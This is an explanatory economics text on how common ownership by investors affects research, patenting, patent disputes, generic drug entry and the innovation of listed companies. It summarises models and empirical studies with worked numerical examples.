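The rise in investment does not necessarily help consumers. In one of Stenbacka and Van Moer's examples, each firm's chance of success is 35% under separate ownership, 33% at the low point and 37% at the peak. Solving the example shows that total surplus at the peak is about 1% higher than under separate ownership, but consumer surplus is more than 40% lower, because prices are almost three times as high when both firms succeed. The published version, *Overlapping ownership and product innovation* (2023), reports that common ownership can also benefit consumers, particularly when projects are complex. It also finds that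 when an older technology is already in use, competition has to soften more before investment rises.

### When only one firm tries

R can also be negative. Success is then still worth having if the rival fails, but if the rival succeeds, a second success would reduce the rival's profit, weighted by κ, by more than it would earn. Stenbacka and Van Moer assumed that each additional dollar removes the same share of the remaining chance of failure, and found that only one of the firms invests when R is negative. Both firms could in principle invest equally, but this balance is unstable. If one invests a little more, the other invests a little less, and so on until one of them stops.

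This never happens with Cournot competition. With Hotelling competition, it happens only if products are close substitutes, which in the street example means traveling the whole street costs less than about 0.26. If the trip costs 0.15, only one firm invests for any κ between about 0.11 and 0.80. A modest profit weight can therefore be enough to keep one firm from investing, without any agreement between the two. When κ is above 0.80, prices with two sellers are so high that investing is again worthwhile for the second firm.

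When one firm drops out, the other increases its spending just enough to keep total spending and the chance of at least one success unchanged, but there is no longer any chance of two competing products. In one example, separately owned firms have a 63% chance of at least one success and a 15% chance that both succeed. When only one firm invests, the chance of a success is still 61%, but customers always face a monopoly. Profits jump when a firm drops out, and total surplus falls. Someone who looked only at research spending, or at whether the product appeared, would hardly notice the change.

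### Racing to enter a market

In some races, the firms already have a product and must decide when to launch it. Zormpas and Ruble (2021), in *The dynamics of preemptive and follower investments with overlapping ownership*, modeled two firms that can each enter a new market by paying a fixed cost. The market grows and shrinks unpredictably, so the firms have a reason to wait. The first firm to enter has a monopoly until the second one follows.

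In the model, the second firm to enter earns δ and reduces the first firm's profit by 1 − δ, both as shares of monopoly profit. Its managers put weight κ on the first firm's profit, so they value entry at R = δ − κ(1 − δ), the same R as in Stenbacka and Van Moer's model. The second firm enters when the market reaches a size proportional to 1/R. With Cournot competition, a higher κ lowers R, so the second firm waits longer.

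The first firm can therefore expect a longer monopoly, which gives both firms more reason to be first. Each tries to enter just before the other, so the first entry happens earlier than it would under separate ownership.

We can calculate the size of the effect with parameters from one of Zormpas and Ruble's examples. Let a market size of 1 be the point at which a permanent monopoly would just cover its costs.

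| Profit weight κ | Market size at first entry | Market size at second entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 7.4 |
| just below 1 | 1.00 | almost never reached |
| 1 | 1.73 | never |

At κ = 1 the race ends, and the date of first entry jumps to a much later point. The firms then act as a single decision-maker, which has no rival to beat and prefers to wait until the market is large enough to make a loss unlikely.

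At κ = 0.9, each firm has only a tenth as much to gain from being first as it would under separate ownership. The firms still race because a firm can get ahead by entering a moment earlier, which costs almost nothing. In the patent race, by contrast, additional speed costs more and more, so a firm with less to gain from winning spends less on speed. Common ownership is therefore more likely to slow research than to delay the launch of a finished product.

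Zormpas and Ruble cite one finding consistent with their model. In a working paper, Aslan (2019) finds that makers of consumer goods introduce products sooner when they share more owners. The model's result would reverse if common ownership softened competition enough to raise R, as it does over part of the range with Hotelling competition. The second firm would then enter sooner and the first later. Zormpas and Ruble also assume that every firm enters at the same scale. They let firms choose their capacity in *Strategic capacity investment with overlapping ownership* (2024), and find that the first firm still enters earlier, but on a smaller scale.

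Customers get the product earlier but wait longer for competition. Zormpas and Ruble found that some common ownership can raise total surplus when demand is fairly predictable, but that having none is best when demand is volatile enough. In their three main examples, raising κ all the way to 1 reduced total surplus by 14%, 23% and 40% compared with separate ownership. The loss was largest where demand was most predictable.

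Investors may not benefit either. If common owners influence when firms enter but not how much they produce, raising κ lowers the value of both firms as long as κ stays below 1. The rush to be first uses up the additional monopoly profit, and the second firm enters later than would maximize its own profits. In López and Vives's model of gradual cost-cutting, by contrast, a higher κ always raises profits.

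### Cheaper production without spillovers

Stenbacka and Van Moer's Hotelling result concerns new products. Shelegia and Spiegel (2024), in *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*, found that without spillovers, a higher κ can also increase research into cheaper production, whereas in the simpler cost-cutting model it lowers that research. They studied cross-ownership, but with two firms the analysis is essentially the same for common ownership. A firm with a 20% stake in its rival, for example, has a profit weight of 0.2.

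Two firms sell identical products and compete on price. Each starts with a cost of c per item and can invest in a project that lowers this cost to zero if it succeeds. If both succeed or both fail, competition drives the price down to cost and neither makes a profit. A firm therefore profits only if it succeeds and its rival fails.

Under separate ownership, a sole innovator can charge only c, the old unit cost, because the other firm would undercut any higher price. A rival that gets a share κ of the innovator's profit has less reason to undercut, because it would have to produce at the old cost and would lose its share of the profit the innovator makes at zero cost. The innovator can therefore charge c/(1 − κ), up to the monopoly price. Shelegia and Spiegel call this the price effect, and it encourages research. A cannibalization effect works against it, because a firm's own success might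 prevent its rival from being the sole innovator, and the firm now shares in that loss.

Suppose that c is 60, that customers will pay at most 100, and that achieving a success probability of s costs 100s². With separate owners, each firm succeeds 23% of the time. If each firm holds 20% of the other, a sole innovator charges 75 and the success rate rises to 26%. With stakes of 40%, the price reaches 100 and the success rate reaches 29%. Stakes above 40% cannot raise the price further, but the cannibalization effect keeps growing, so research starts to decline.

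Customers lose even as research increases. In this example, their expected surplus per item falls from 43 under separate ownership to 38 with stakes of 20% and 29 with stakes of 40%. They gain when both firms succeed, because the price drops to zero, but lose when only one does, because the price is then higher than if neither had succeeded.

Unequal stakes shift research from one firm to the other. If the first firm holds 20% of the second, and the second holds none of the first, the first firm's success rate falls from 23% to 19%, while the second firm's rises to 31%. The first firm does less research because it would be competing with its own investment. The second does more because its part-owner will let it charge a higher price. The total rises slightly, but the second firm does most of the research.

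## Duplicated projects and shared knowledge: evidence from drugs and patents

A common owner could change research a great deal without changing total spending, by influencing which projects continue and who learns from them. Two laboratories with budgets of $50 million a year each, for example, spend the same total whether they work on the same drug or different ones. The large studies of listed companies mostly track spending and patent counts, so they would miss much of this effect. The most detailed evidence comes from drug development, where every project goes through the same stages of testing, and from patents, which list the earlier patents they build on.

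### When a rival start-up pulls ahead

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and usually provide the money in stages. A firm that has backed two start-ups with similar drugs may have a reason to stop one of the projects, and it can do so by refusing to fund the next stage. An index fund, by contrast, depends on managers to take its other holdings into account.

*Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) studied what happens to a drug start-up when a competitor makes progress on a closely related project. It compared start-ups that shared an investor with the competitor to those that did not. Both groups get the same bad news, so a difference in their responses is more likely to come from the shared investor. Knowledge at Wharton's *How common ownership of start-ups improves innovation efficiency* reports that the data covered 1,045 projects in Phase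 I, the first stage of testing in people, at 481 American start-ups with 764 venture capital investors. Of these start-ups, 39% shared an investor with a close competitor.

A start-up that had fallen behind was less likely to advance its project or raise more venture capital if it shared an investor with the leader. Other investors often did not replace the missing money. The effect on funding was stronger when the shared investor owned a larger stake in the lagging start-up, which suggests that the investor's control contributed to the effect.

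Many of the lagging start-ups changed direction instead of closing. Their shared investors steered them toward kinds of drugs that did not overlap with the leader's, and the start-ups formed financing alliances with large drug companies in those fields. In 2012, for example, the venture capital firm NEA had stakes in two Boston start-ups, Intarcia and Rhythm, that were both testing obesity drugs in Phase I trials. Rhythm's drug reached Phase II by December. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which gave up its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

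How start-ups that share an investor with a rival fare depends partly on which was funded first. In a study of start-ups and their venture capital investors, Leccese finds that if an investor has backed one company and later funds another in the same line of business, the later one raises more capital than companies that don't share an investor with a rival. The company funded first tends to do worse, unless the two investments came in the same year.

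### Saving money or avoiding competition

A common owner might stop the lagging project to save the cost of a duplicate, to protect the leading project from a competing drug, or both. Suppose a drug would earn $1,000 million if it had no competitor, and two such drugs would earn $400 million each. The leading project has a 30% chance of approval, while the lagging one has a 10% chance and needs another $70 million.

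For an investor who owns only the laggard, the expected revenue is

10% × (70% × $1,000 million + 30% × $400 million) = $82 million,

so the project is worth finishing. An investor with equal stakes in both start-ups also counts the $600 million that the leader would lose if both drugs succeeded. In that event, the second approval reduces the combined revenue by $200 million, and the expected gain from continuing is

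10% × (70% × $1,000 million − 30% × $200 million) = $64 million.

This is less than the remaining cost, so the common owner stops the project. The calculation is the same as in Stenbacka and Van Moer's model of product innovation, with R = −0.2.

Taylor and colleagues find signs that investors want both to avoid paying for the same research twice and to gain market power. The effects are stronger where research is expensive, which fits the first motive. They are also stronger where the two projects use similar technology and where there was already little competition, which fits the second. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Li, Liu and Taylor emphasized the second motive, describing the result as stifled competition, but only in limited circumstances, such as markets with few competitors.

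A third possibility is that a shared investor gives up on the laggard sooner because it knows more than outsiders about how well the leader is doing. Other investors might then stay away because they take the withdrawal as a bad sign. This would also make the laggard less likely to continue, even if the shared investor gave no thought to competition between the two drugs.

### Whether fewer attempts mean fewer drugs

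Taylor and colleagues also found that drug categories with more common ownership had more approvals per dollar of venture capital. They don't claim that common ownership caused this, but they regard it as consistent with less wasteful duplication.

Approvals per dollar can rise even when the number of approvals falls. The next table continues the example, assuming that the leader also needs another $70 million and that the two projects succeed or fail independently. In the last row, the investor moves the laggard's money to another disease's drug, which also has a 10% chance of approval.

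| What happens to the lagging project | Money spent | Expected approvals | Approvals per $100 million | Chance of a drug for the original disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It continues | $140 million | 0.40 | 0.29 | 37% |
| It stops | $70 million | 0.30 | 0.43 | 30% |
| Its money goes to another disease | $140 million | 0.40 | 0.29 | 30% |

When the project stops, approvals per dollar rise by half, but patients with the original disease are less likely to get any drug. Redirecting the money to another disease restores the expected number of approvals and avoids the risk of two drugs for the same purpose, but approvals per dollar across both diseases are no higher than when the investor funded both rivals. Approvals per dollar rise when investors drop projects with poor chances, but this ratio doesn't measure whether society loses something by having fewer of those projects.

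A second attempt adds less if the two projects would fail for the same reason. Suppose both drugs act on the same protein, and there is a 60% chance that acting on it does nothing for the disease. If it helps, the leader has a 75% chance of approval and the laggard 25%. Each project's overall chance is the same as before, but continuing the laggard now raises the chance of at least one approval only from 30% to 32.5%.

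Taylor and colleagues find the strongest effects among similar projects, where stopping one probably reduces the chance of success the least. But similar drugs would also have competed most closely, so stopping one may raise prices more for patients. Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton that a common owner can correct the overspending in patent races, which Loury's model predicts. That argument supports restraining research spending, but not restraining price competition.

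Nobody has yet measured the two effects on the same scale. In *Welfare Effects of Common Ownership by Venture Capital Firms*, Arnold proposes to do so for biotechnology with a model of both investors' funding decisions and the market for finished drugs. So far, there is good evidence that common owners stop or redirect lagging projects, but only weak evidence on whether patients end up with more useful drugs. An investor with stakes in several AI developers could face a similar choice between letting them attempt the same projects in parallel and dividing the projects among them.

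### Passing on what one firm has learned

A common owner can also help firms learn from one another. Venture capital investors often sit on the boards of the companies they back, so they know what each is working on and can introduce people who have solved similar problems. Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, see great potential in such sharing. An earlier study by Eldar, Grennan and Waldock found that common investors help start-ups grow by passing information between them and steering each opportunity to the company best placed to use it.

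Rivalry can limit knowledge sharing even between companies that sell different products. Venture capital firms usually run several funds, each with its own pool of money, and companies in the same fund may have to compete for the next round of financing. *Exchanges of innovation resources inside venture capital portfolios* (González-Uribe, 2020) studied how knowledge moves among companies with the same investor. According to Antón and colleagues' summary, spillovers are larger between companies in different funds, which do not compete for the same money. A founder who knows that an investor also backs a rival may also have reason to tell that investor less.

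Knowledge also seems to move between listed companies that share investors, although these investors are more distant. Kostovetsky and Manconi (2017, revised 2020), in *Common Institutional Ownership and Diffusion of Innovation*, found that companies cite one another's patents more often when they have the same institutional investors. This correlation alone proves little, because an investor who likes semiconductors will buy several semiconductor companies, which would cite one another anyway.

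To avoid this problem, Kostovetsky and Manconi used the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000, two stock indexes that divide American companies by size. The first contains roughly the thousand largest and the second the next two thousand. Two companies on opposite sides of the dividing line may be almost the same size, but different index funds buy them. When a company crossed the line, it gained owners in common with the companies in its new index, and those companies began to cite its patents more. Kostovetsky and Manconi found a similar result when two financial institutions merged, which gives companies a common owner without changing the companies themselves.

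These two tests make it more likely that common ownership leads to more citations, but they are less informative about how. A citation may mean that an engineer learned from the earlier patent, or only that a lawyer listed it. Antón and colleagues cite evidence that after 2005 patent attorneys began adding hundreds of citations they would previously have left out. Moving between indexes may also bring a company to the attention of new analysts and business partners, so other companies in its new index might notice its patents without any help from investors.

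### When one firm's patent blocks another's work

Other companies gain little from a discovery if a patent keeps them from using it. Suppose a company spends $80 million to develop a medical scanner that would bring in $100 million after production costs, and then learns that the scanner infringes another company's patent. Because the $80 million is already spent, the company would rather pay a $50 million fee than abandon the product, and it loses $30 million overall. If it expects this problem, which economists call hold-up, it won't develop the scanner, even though the project would have produced a $20 million gain for the two companies together.

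The two companies could agree on a fee before the work begins, but it is hard to know at that stage which patents the product will need, and explaining the plan to the patent holder might help a competitor. Earlier studies cited in *Does shareholder overlap alleviate patent holdup?* (Geng, Hau and colleagues, 2025) found that patent hold-up reduces later research by 10% to 50%.

An investor with equal stakes in both companies gains nothing from the fee, which only moves money from one holding to the other. But the investor loses if nobody develops the scanner. Common owners therefore have a reason to want the patent holder to charge less or not enforce the patent.

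Geng and colleagues tested this on 3,487 listed American companies from 1991 to 2017. For every patent, they looked up the earlier patents it cited and measured the ownership overlap between the citing and cited companies by adding up each investor's smaller stake in the two. If one investor owns 4% of the citing company and 1% of the cited one, and another owns 2% and 6%, the overlap is 1% + 2% = 3%. They gave more weight to citations of patents with more similar claims. The average overlap was 6.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across companies.

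Companies with more overlap had more successful patents. Geng and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in overlap raises citations by 10.55%, but this is a percentage of the average logarithm of citations. Their estimate implies about 53% more actual citations. Most of that increase comes from companies filing more patents, since the average patent receives only about 7% more citations. Research spending rises by 5.5%.

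The large effect on citations may be overstated. For research spending, Geng and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. This reduced the estimate by about two-thirds, from 17% for the same change in overlap, which suggests that companies with more overlap spent heavily for other reasons. For citations, they instead adjusted for each company's patent record before the study period. If that adjustment is weaker, the 53% estimate is too high. Companies may also cite one another more simply because they share owners, as Kostovetsky and Manconi found, and some of these additional citations would then be weak evidence of patent quality.

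Other checks support the hold-up explanation. The effect disappeared when Geng and colleagues replaced the companies that owned the earlier patents with others that had similar products and technology. If the effect came from investors generally favoring a promising field, it should have appeared with the replacements too. Investors also did not build up stakes in both companies shortly before the citation appeared. The share of patents that seemed to serve mainly as bargaining chips fell with more overlap, from an average of 2.2% to about 1.3%, so the increase in patenting does not seem to come from companies preparing for disputes.

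The effect on citations was about 70% larger in computers and electronics than in pharmaceuticals. A phone or computer may depend on hundreds of patents held by many companies, while a drug often relies on a single new substance. Common owners have more opportunities to ease hold-up when a product combines many companies' inventions.

### Leaving patents unenforced

Lawsuits are a more direct sign of conflict over patents. In a given year, 0.168% of company pairs in the same industry with a citation between them went to court over patents, about 17 times the rate for pairs without one. Geng and colleagues matched 846 pairs that were in court with 1,536 similar pairs that were not. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap lowered the chance that a pair was in court by 12 percentage points. More than a third of the pairs in this sample were in court, far above the actual rate, so the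 change in the actual yearly risk is a small fraction of a percentage point. Antón and colleagues cite a study by Chiao and co-authors that also finds fewer lawsuits and faster settlements between companies with common owners.

Some investors have put pressure on companies to settle. Geng and colleagues quote an officer of the pension manager TIAA-CREF, who said that his fund owned shares in both companies in Pennzoil's lawsuit against Texaco and in Apple's against Microsoft, and used those holdings to speed up a resolution.

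Antón and colleagues suggest that managers with common owners might let patent infringements pass even without pressure to do so, because enforcing a patent takes money and effort. Other companies that expect this would find it safer to build on the patented work. But the patent holder would earn less from its discovery, and its managers will accept that only to the extent that they value the other company's gain. If their profit weight is low, they might do less research or keep their results secret.

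It is also unclear which investors matter. Geng and colleagues left out shares held by exchange-traded funds, most of which follow an index, arguing that such funds have little reason to intervene in disputes. An earlier version of the work, *Technological Progress and Ownership Structure* by Geng, Hau and Lai, found the strongest effects for large stakes and long-term investors. The Russell index results, however, depend on shares that funds buy automatically, which suggests that passive investors matter too. The difference may arise because companies need less involvement from investors to cite each other's patents than to give up lawsuits.

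### Generic drugs that arrive late

A patent dispute can also end with less competition. When a drug's patents expire, other companies may sell generic versions, which are copies with the same active ingredient. They can enter earlier by challenging the patents in court. The original producer, known as the brand company, can lose up to 90% of its revenue. *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol, 2025) cites an estimate that keeping a generic out is worth $4.3 billion to the brand company on average, while the right to enter is worth about $204 million to the generic company.

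With these figures, a profit weight of just under 0.05 ($204 million divided by $4.3 billion) is enough to make entry unattractive.

Newham and colleagues examined 395 American drug markets that opened to generics between 2004 and 2014. They paired each brand company with every generic company that had experience with the same form of drug, such as tablets or injections, which gave 34,144 possible entries. Only 2.8% happened within a year and a half. An increase of one standard deviation in common ownership lowered the probability of entry by 13% to 16%, depending on the measure. When common owners held more than half of the large stakes in the two companies, the probability fell by more than half compared with pairs with no common owners.

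Investors might have bought or sold shares because they expected a generic to enter. Newham and colleagues therefore also based estimates on whether both companies belonged to the same index of pharmaceutical stocks. Index membership affects who owns the companies but has no obvious connection with a particular drug. These estimates were about the same size, though less precise.

Other generic companies did not fill the gap. A one-standard-deviation increase in common ownership in a market reduced the number of generics that entered within a year and a half by 14% and delayed the first one by about three months. The chance that no generic entered at all rose by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 20%. Most of the effect came from the most experienced generic companies, which are probably the hardest to replace. Newham and colleagues also suggest that when one commonly owned company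 stays out, a second has more reason to do the same, because the first generic to enter does the most damage to the brand company.

This fits Zormpas and Ruble's model, in which common ownership makes the second company wait longer to enter a market. But the effect is smaller than the formula for the profit weight implies, since the average weight in the sample was 0.067, already above the threshold of 0.05. This may be partly because a company that expects other generics to enter anyway would do the brand company much less harm by joining them, and partly because shareholders have less influence than the formula assumes. Newham and colleagues estimate that even complete common ownership would have less than half the effect of the brand company owning the generic company outright.

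Common ownership restrains competition from generics, as it does among drug start-ups, but with less benefit. Copying a known drug costs far less than developing a new one, so keeping a generic out saves little duplicated research. The main benefit for innovation would be indirect, because a longer monopoly makes developing new drugs more profitable. Patients and insurers pay for this through higher prices.

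### Paying the challenger to stay out

Patent lawsuit settlements are one explanation for the missing generics. Xie and Gerakos (2020, *The Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*) studied lawsuits by brand companies against generic companies that had challenged their patents. When the generic company's shareholders owned more of the brand company, relative to their stake in the generic company, the two sides were more likely to reach a settlement in which the brand company pays the generic company to stay out of the market. An early version of the study used 1,339 patent challenges from 2003 to 2016 (Li, 2018, *Discussion of "Institutional cross-holdings and generic entry in the pharmaceutical industry"*). A later version reports that the brand company's share price also rose more around the settlement when this ownership overlap was larger (Gerakos and Xie, 2019, *Institutional Horizontal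 Shareholdings and Generic Entry in the Pharmaceutical Industry*).

One such settlement can keep several companies out. Under American rules, the first generic company to challenge a patent gets 180 days during which the regulator approves no other challenger's version. The 180 days begin only when the first company starts selling, so if it settles and delays its launch, the others may have to wait too.

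Schmalz and Xie (2026), in *Common Ownership May Reduce the Entry of Cheaper Generic Drugs*, argue that some generic companies engage in "fake entry", challenging a patent to become the first challenger and then giving up that position. Generic companies whose largest shareholders had more to gain from the brand company's profits had a 28.2% chance of being the first to challenge, compared with 16.7% for others. Once the brand company had sued, 48.9% of them settled, compared with 38.1% of the others.

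Factors other than common ownership can explain some of this. A settlement avoids the cost and risk of a trial, and large generic companies may both attract more institutional investors and file challenges sooner. The change in share prices after settlements is harder to explain this way. Both companies' shares rose when they had little common ownership, but when common ownership was high, the brand company's shares rose by a further percentage point and the generic company's shares fell. A generic company acting only in its own interest would not usually accept terms that made it less valuable.

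Counting patent challenges would give the wrong impression of competition in these markets, because the companies most closely tied to the brand company file more first challenges, but fewer of them go on to sell the drug. Counting lawsuits could also mislead, since the quick settlements that help a later inventor of computer hardware may keep a cheaper drug off the market.

### The vaccine letter of 2020

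In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of investors publicly asked drug companies to share their research. Reuters' *Institutional investors tell Big Pharma to cooperate on coronavirus* reports that the investors held shares in 15 large drug companies and managed more than 1.9 trillion euros. They included the Dutch pension manager PGGM, the Nordic bank Nordea and the Japanese firm Nomura. By the end of the month, about sixty investors with some 5 trillion euros had joined the request, according to NL Times' *Investors call on pharmaceutical firms to team up in Covid-19 fight* (2020).

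The statement published by PGGM (2020) asked the companies to collaborate and to share relevant data with governments, universities and one another. On patents, it said only that enforcing them "should not run counter to" the companies' responsibility to provide affordable medicines worldwide. The *Financial Times*, in an article that Antón and colleagues quote, described a stronger request, that companies share any relevant findings on a vaccine and stop enforcing relevant patents. ICCR, a coalition of faith-based investors, separately asked companies not to enforce their rights in poorer countries.

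The motive was partly financial. One investor told the *Financial Times* that the economic crisis had hit fund returns very hard, and that getting drug companies to collaborate was one way to help those returns recover. An investor with shares in airlines, shops and banks could gain more from an early end to the pandemic than from the profits on any single vaccine. Such an investor would want rival drug companies to share knowledge mainly because it would help the rest of the economy.

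The University of Oxford Faculty of Law summary also describes meetings at which common owners demanded that biotechnology executives better defend their drug prices.

The letter probably didn't change much. Frank Wagemans, who represented one of the investors, told Reuters that the investors had different views on whether to sell their shares or do something else if a company ignored them. Some cooperation had also begun before the letter. *Drug companies should drop their patents and collaborate to fight coronavirus* (City St George's, 2020) reports that AbbVie announced in March that it would stop enforcing its patent on Kaletra, an HIV medicine. Later in the year, AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said that vaccine developers had agreed to hand over their manufacturing capacity to a competitor if their own vaccine failed. But Scrip's *COVID-19 Pandemic Turns Big Pharma Rivals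 Into Bedfellows*, which quotes him, notes that Pfizer had made a similar promise in the early months of the pandemic. The industry did not give way on patents in general, and in May its international federation, IFPMA, published a defense of them, *Intellectual property is not a hindrance but a help to end Covid-19* (2020).

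## Evidence from listed companies

Drug start-ups and patent disputes are convenient to study because it is usually clear who competes with whom. A large listed company resembles many others, some in technology and some in products, and its owners may hold shares in any of them. Antón and colleagues measured both kinds of similarity between pairs of listed American companies from 1985 to 2015 and combined these measures with ownership data. Their main results use about 31,000 observations for research spending and 28,000 for patents, each covering one company in one year.

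### Measuring who learns and who competes

Antón and colleagues measured technological proximity from patents, which the patent office sorts into technology classes. Two companies that spread their patents across the classes in the same proportions have a proximity of 1, and two with no classes in common have a proximity of 0. A company with half its patents in batteries and half in motors has a proximity of 0.71 to one that patents only batteries. An alternative version of the measure, which gave similar results, also treats two classes as related if the same companies often patent in both.

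Product proximity was calculated from the business descriptions that listed companies file every year. The economists Hoberg and Phillips developed this measure, which is high when two companies use the same product words with similar frequency. It replaced a measure based on sales, which had placed IBM close to Apple and far from Intel. Both proximity measures show how much two companies could learn from each other or compete, not how much they actually do.

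They then calculated two totals for each company i:

T = Σ κ_ij × (technological proximity of i and j) × G_j

P = Σ κ_ij × (product proximity of i and j) × G_j

The sums run over all other companies, and G_j is company j's accumulated research spending, with 15% of the existing total written off each year. T is large when a company's owners also own research-intensive companies in the same technical fields, and P is large when they also own research-intensive companies that sell similar products.

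Antón and colleagues related T and P to three outcomes: research spending as a share of the company's assets, the number of patents weighted by how often later patents cite them, and the stock market value of the patents, estimated from how the company's share price moves in the three days after each patent is issued. Citations are a better guide to scientific value, while share prices are a better guide to private profit. The two can differ. For example, a patent on a minor advance may be worth a lot to its owner if it keeps competitors out.

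The regressions compare each company's innovation with its own record, controlling for its size, its equipment per worker, the share of it owned by institutions, and trends common to all companies. They also control for the amount of research nearby, regardless of who owns it, so that T does not simply reflect busy technical fields.

### More innovation at half the companies, less at the other half

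The results agree with the model's predictions for all three outcomes.

| Outcome | Coefficient on T | Coefficient on P |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | +0.0051 | −0.0046 |
| Citation-weighted patents | +0.072 | −0.066 |
| Stock market value of patents | +0.101 | −0.102 |

All six coefficients are statistically significant. Both totals enter as logarithms, so the effects are given here for a doubling. The regressions predict about 5% more citation-weighted patents when T doubles and P stays the same, and about 4.5% fewer when P doubles and T stays the same. Research spending averages around 9% of a company's assets, and the predicted changes are between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points.

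The two coefficients in each row are almost the same size. If a company's κ with every other company doubled, T and P would both double, and the two effects would nearly cancel. This is why Antón and colleagues found little connection between common ownership and innovation on average. When they left T and P out, the association was slightly negative, and significant only for the stock market value of patents.

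The effect varies widely around the average. Antón and colleagues' regressions predict that raising κ by 0.15 (one standard deviation) between every pair of companies would increase citation-weighted patents at about half the companies and reduce them at the other half. The split is about the same for the stock market value of patents.

For a typical company, the two effects nearly cancel. The averages in the data imply a κ of about 0.11 toward its technological neighbors and 0.14 toward companies with similar products. Adding 0.15 to both raises its predicted citation-weighted patents by about 6% through T and lowers them by about 5% through P.

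Because the regressions use logarithms, adding 0.15 to κ has a bigger effect where κ was small to begin with. Whether a company falls in the positive or negative half therefore depends on how much it already shares owners with each kind of neighbor. The regressions support the claim that companies innovate more when their common owners also own shares in their technological neighbors, and less when those owners also own shares in their rivals. They support this more directly than Antón and colleagues' slightly different description of the positive half as companies with much to learn and little rivalry.

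The pattern remained when Antón and colleagues gave large companies more weight and when they included only the most innovative industries. The association with research spending mostly fades over three years, while the association with patents mostly grows, as one would expect if patents follow from earlier research decisions.

### BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors

This evidence does not prove that common ownership changed how much companies innovated. Investors' choice of shares could also explain both halves of the pattern, although Antón and colleagues find it hard to think of another simple explanation. Some investors may invest in promising technologies, while others may want steady profits and buy shares in several rivals in a mature industry, where there is less left to discover.

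Ruling this out requires a change in ownership unrelated to research. One candidate is the British bank Barclays's sale of its fund manager, Barclays Global Investors (BGI), to BlackRock. Barclays agreed to the $13.5 billion sale in 2009 because it wanted to strengthen its finances during the financial crisis. As in the mergers that Kostovetsky and Manconi studied, the sale gave companies held by the two managers a common owner.

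Antón and colleagues recalculated every κ at the end of 2008 as though BlackRock and BGI had already merged. The difference from the actual κ shows how strongly the deal affected each company. They then compared companies before and after the deal in three ways:

- The whole-company comparison ranks companies by the increase in their average κ and compares the top quarter with the bottom quarter. It tests whether the deal raised innovation more at companies with close technological neighbors and less at those with close rivals. But a company can rank high because it gained common owners with companies that have nothing to do with it.
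- The pair-by-pair comparison avoids this problem by multiplying the increase in κ for each pair by the pair's proximity. A company counts as affected only if it is in the top quarter for both technology and products. Companies in the bottom quarter for both are the comparison group.
- The opposites comparison takes companies whose common ownership rose a lot with technological neighbors but little with rivals, and compares them with companies where the reverse happened. The model predicts more innovation at the companies that gained owners in common with their technological neighbors.

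| Comparison | Research spending | Citation-weighted patents | Stock market value of patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-company | No clear effect | No clear effect | Higher with close technology, lower with close products |
| Pair-by-pair | No clear effect | No clear effect | Higher with close technology |
| Opposites | No clear effect | Higher with close technology | No clear effect |

The evidence that learning between companies matters is therefore mixed. Three of the nine tests support it, but the outcome affected differs between comparisons, and research spending is never affected. The opposites comparison is also very imprecise, with only 628 observations for patents. Its estimate is an 87% increase in citation-weighted patents, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to almost 250%.

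The evidence on rivalry is weaker still. The negative effect is only marginally significant in the whole-company comparison and disappears in the pair-by-pair comparison, which Antón and colleagues prefer. They say measurement error, too little data, or the absence of any strong effect could explain this.

The timing of the merger is another problem. *Common Ownership and Corporate Innovation Strategy* (Chen, Guha and Haque Simu, 2024) cites Lewellen and Lowry's conclusion that the merger's effects are mixed up with those of the financial crisis. If the crisis hit the companies affected by the merger differently from the others, their patents might have diverged even without it.

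In the abstract of an early 2024 working paper, Antón and colleagues said that their results persisted when they used only the BlackRock deal. In the published abstract, they say that only some did, and they caution in the paper that existing data and methods do not allow strong conclusions about whether common ownership increases innovation. The regressions are good evidence that the sign of the association depends on which companies share owners, but the BlackRock deal adds only limited evidence that ownership is the cause.

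### Studies that look for an average effect

Most other large studies test whether common ownership raises or lowers innovation overall, and their results disagree. If the effects of learning and rivalry nearly cancel out on average, small differences between studies could determine whether the estimated effect is positive or negative.

Chen and colleagues studied 40 mergers between investment institutions from 1992 to 2006, which raised some companies' common ownership with industry rivals. They compared the third of companies with the largest increases from a merger to the third with the smallest, over the five years before and after. They found no significant effect on research spending, patent applications or citations per patent. Their estimate for patents is a fall of about 3%, but it is compatible with anything from a fall of 8% to a rise of 1%, which rules out a large average increase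 but not a moderate decrease.

Chen and colleagues note that such a result could mean either that the two effects cancel or that neither exists. One of their additional checks suggests that rivalry matters. Their main analysis identifies rivals by official industry codes, which can group companies with their own suppliers. When they switched to Hoberg and Phillips's groups, which are based on product descriptions, common ownership was associated with lower research spending and fewer patents. A typical difference in common ownership between companies corresponds to about 5% fewer patents.

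Chen and colleagues give this result little weight because it did not appear with the other definitions. But Antón and colleagues' findings give reason to expect it, since the text-based groups should contain more true rivals. The shorter period might also explain the difference, since the product descriptions are only available from 1996.

He and Huang (2017), in *Product market competition in a world of cross-ownership*, reach a more favorable conclusion about common ownership, which they call cross-ownership. They studied companies whose large institutional shareholders also held large stakes in other companies in the same industry, and used mergers between investors to test for cause and effect. They found that these companies gained market share faster. Common ownership also seemed to encourage joint ventures, alliances and acquisitions within the industry, and to improve innovation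 productivity, which is what companies get out of their research relative to what they put in.

This is consistent with the finding that research spending stays the same, because companies that cooperate may avoid repeating each other's work and get more patents from the same budget. He and Huang interpret their results as a benefit of coordination between companies. Their evidence concerns gains to companies and their investors, and customers may not benefit if the coordination also weakens competition.

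Other studies are more negative. Antón and colleagues report that Chiao, Qiu and Wang found, in data ending in 2008, that research spending, patents and citations were all lower on average where common ownership was higher. *Rising Markups, Common Ownership, and Technological Capacities* (Gibbon and Schain, 2022) describes work by Gutiérrez and Philippon, which found that industries with more common ownership and higher concentration tend to invest less in research and equipment. But it is hard to separate the effect of ownership from other differences between industries. Large funds may hold more of the established industries, which have less need to expand.

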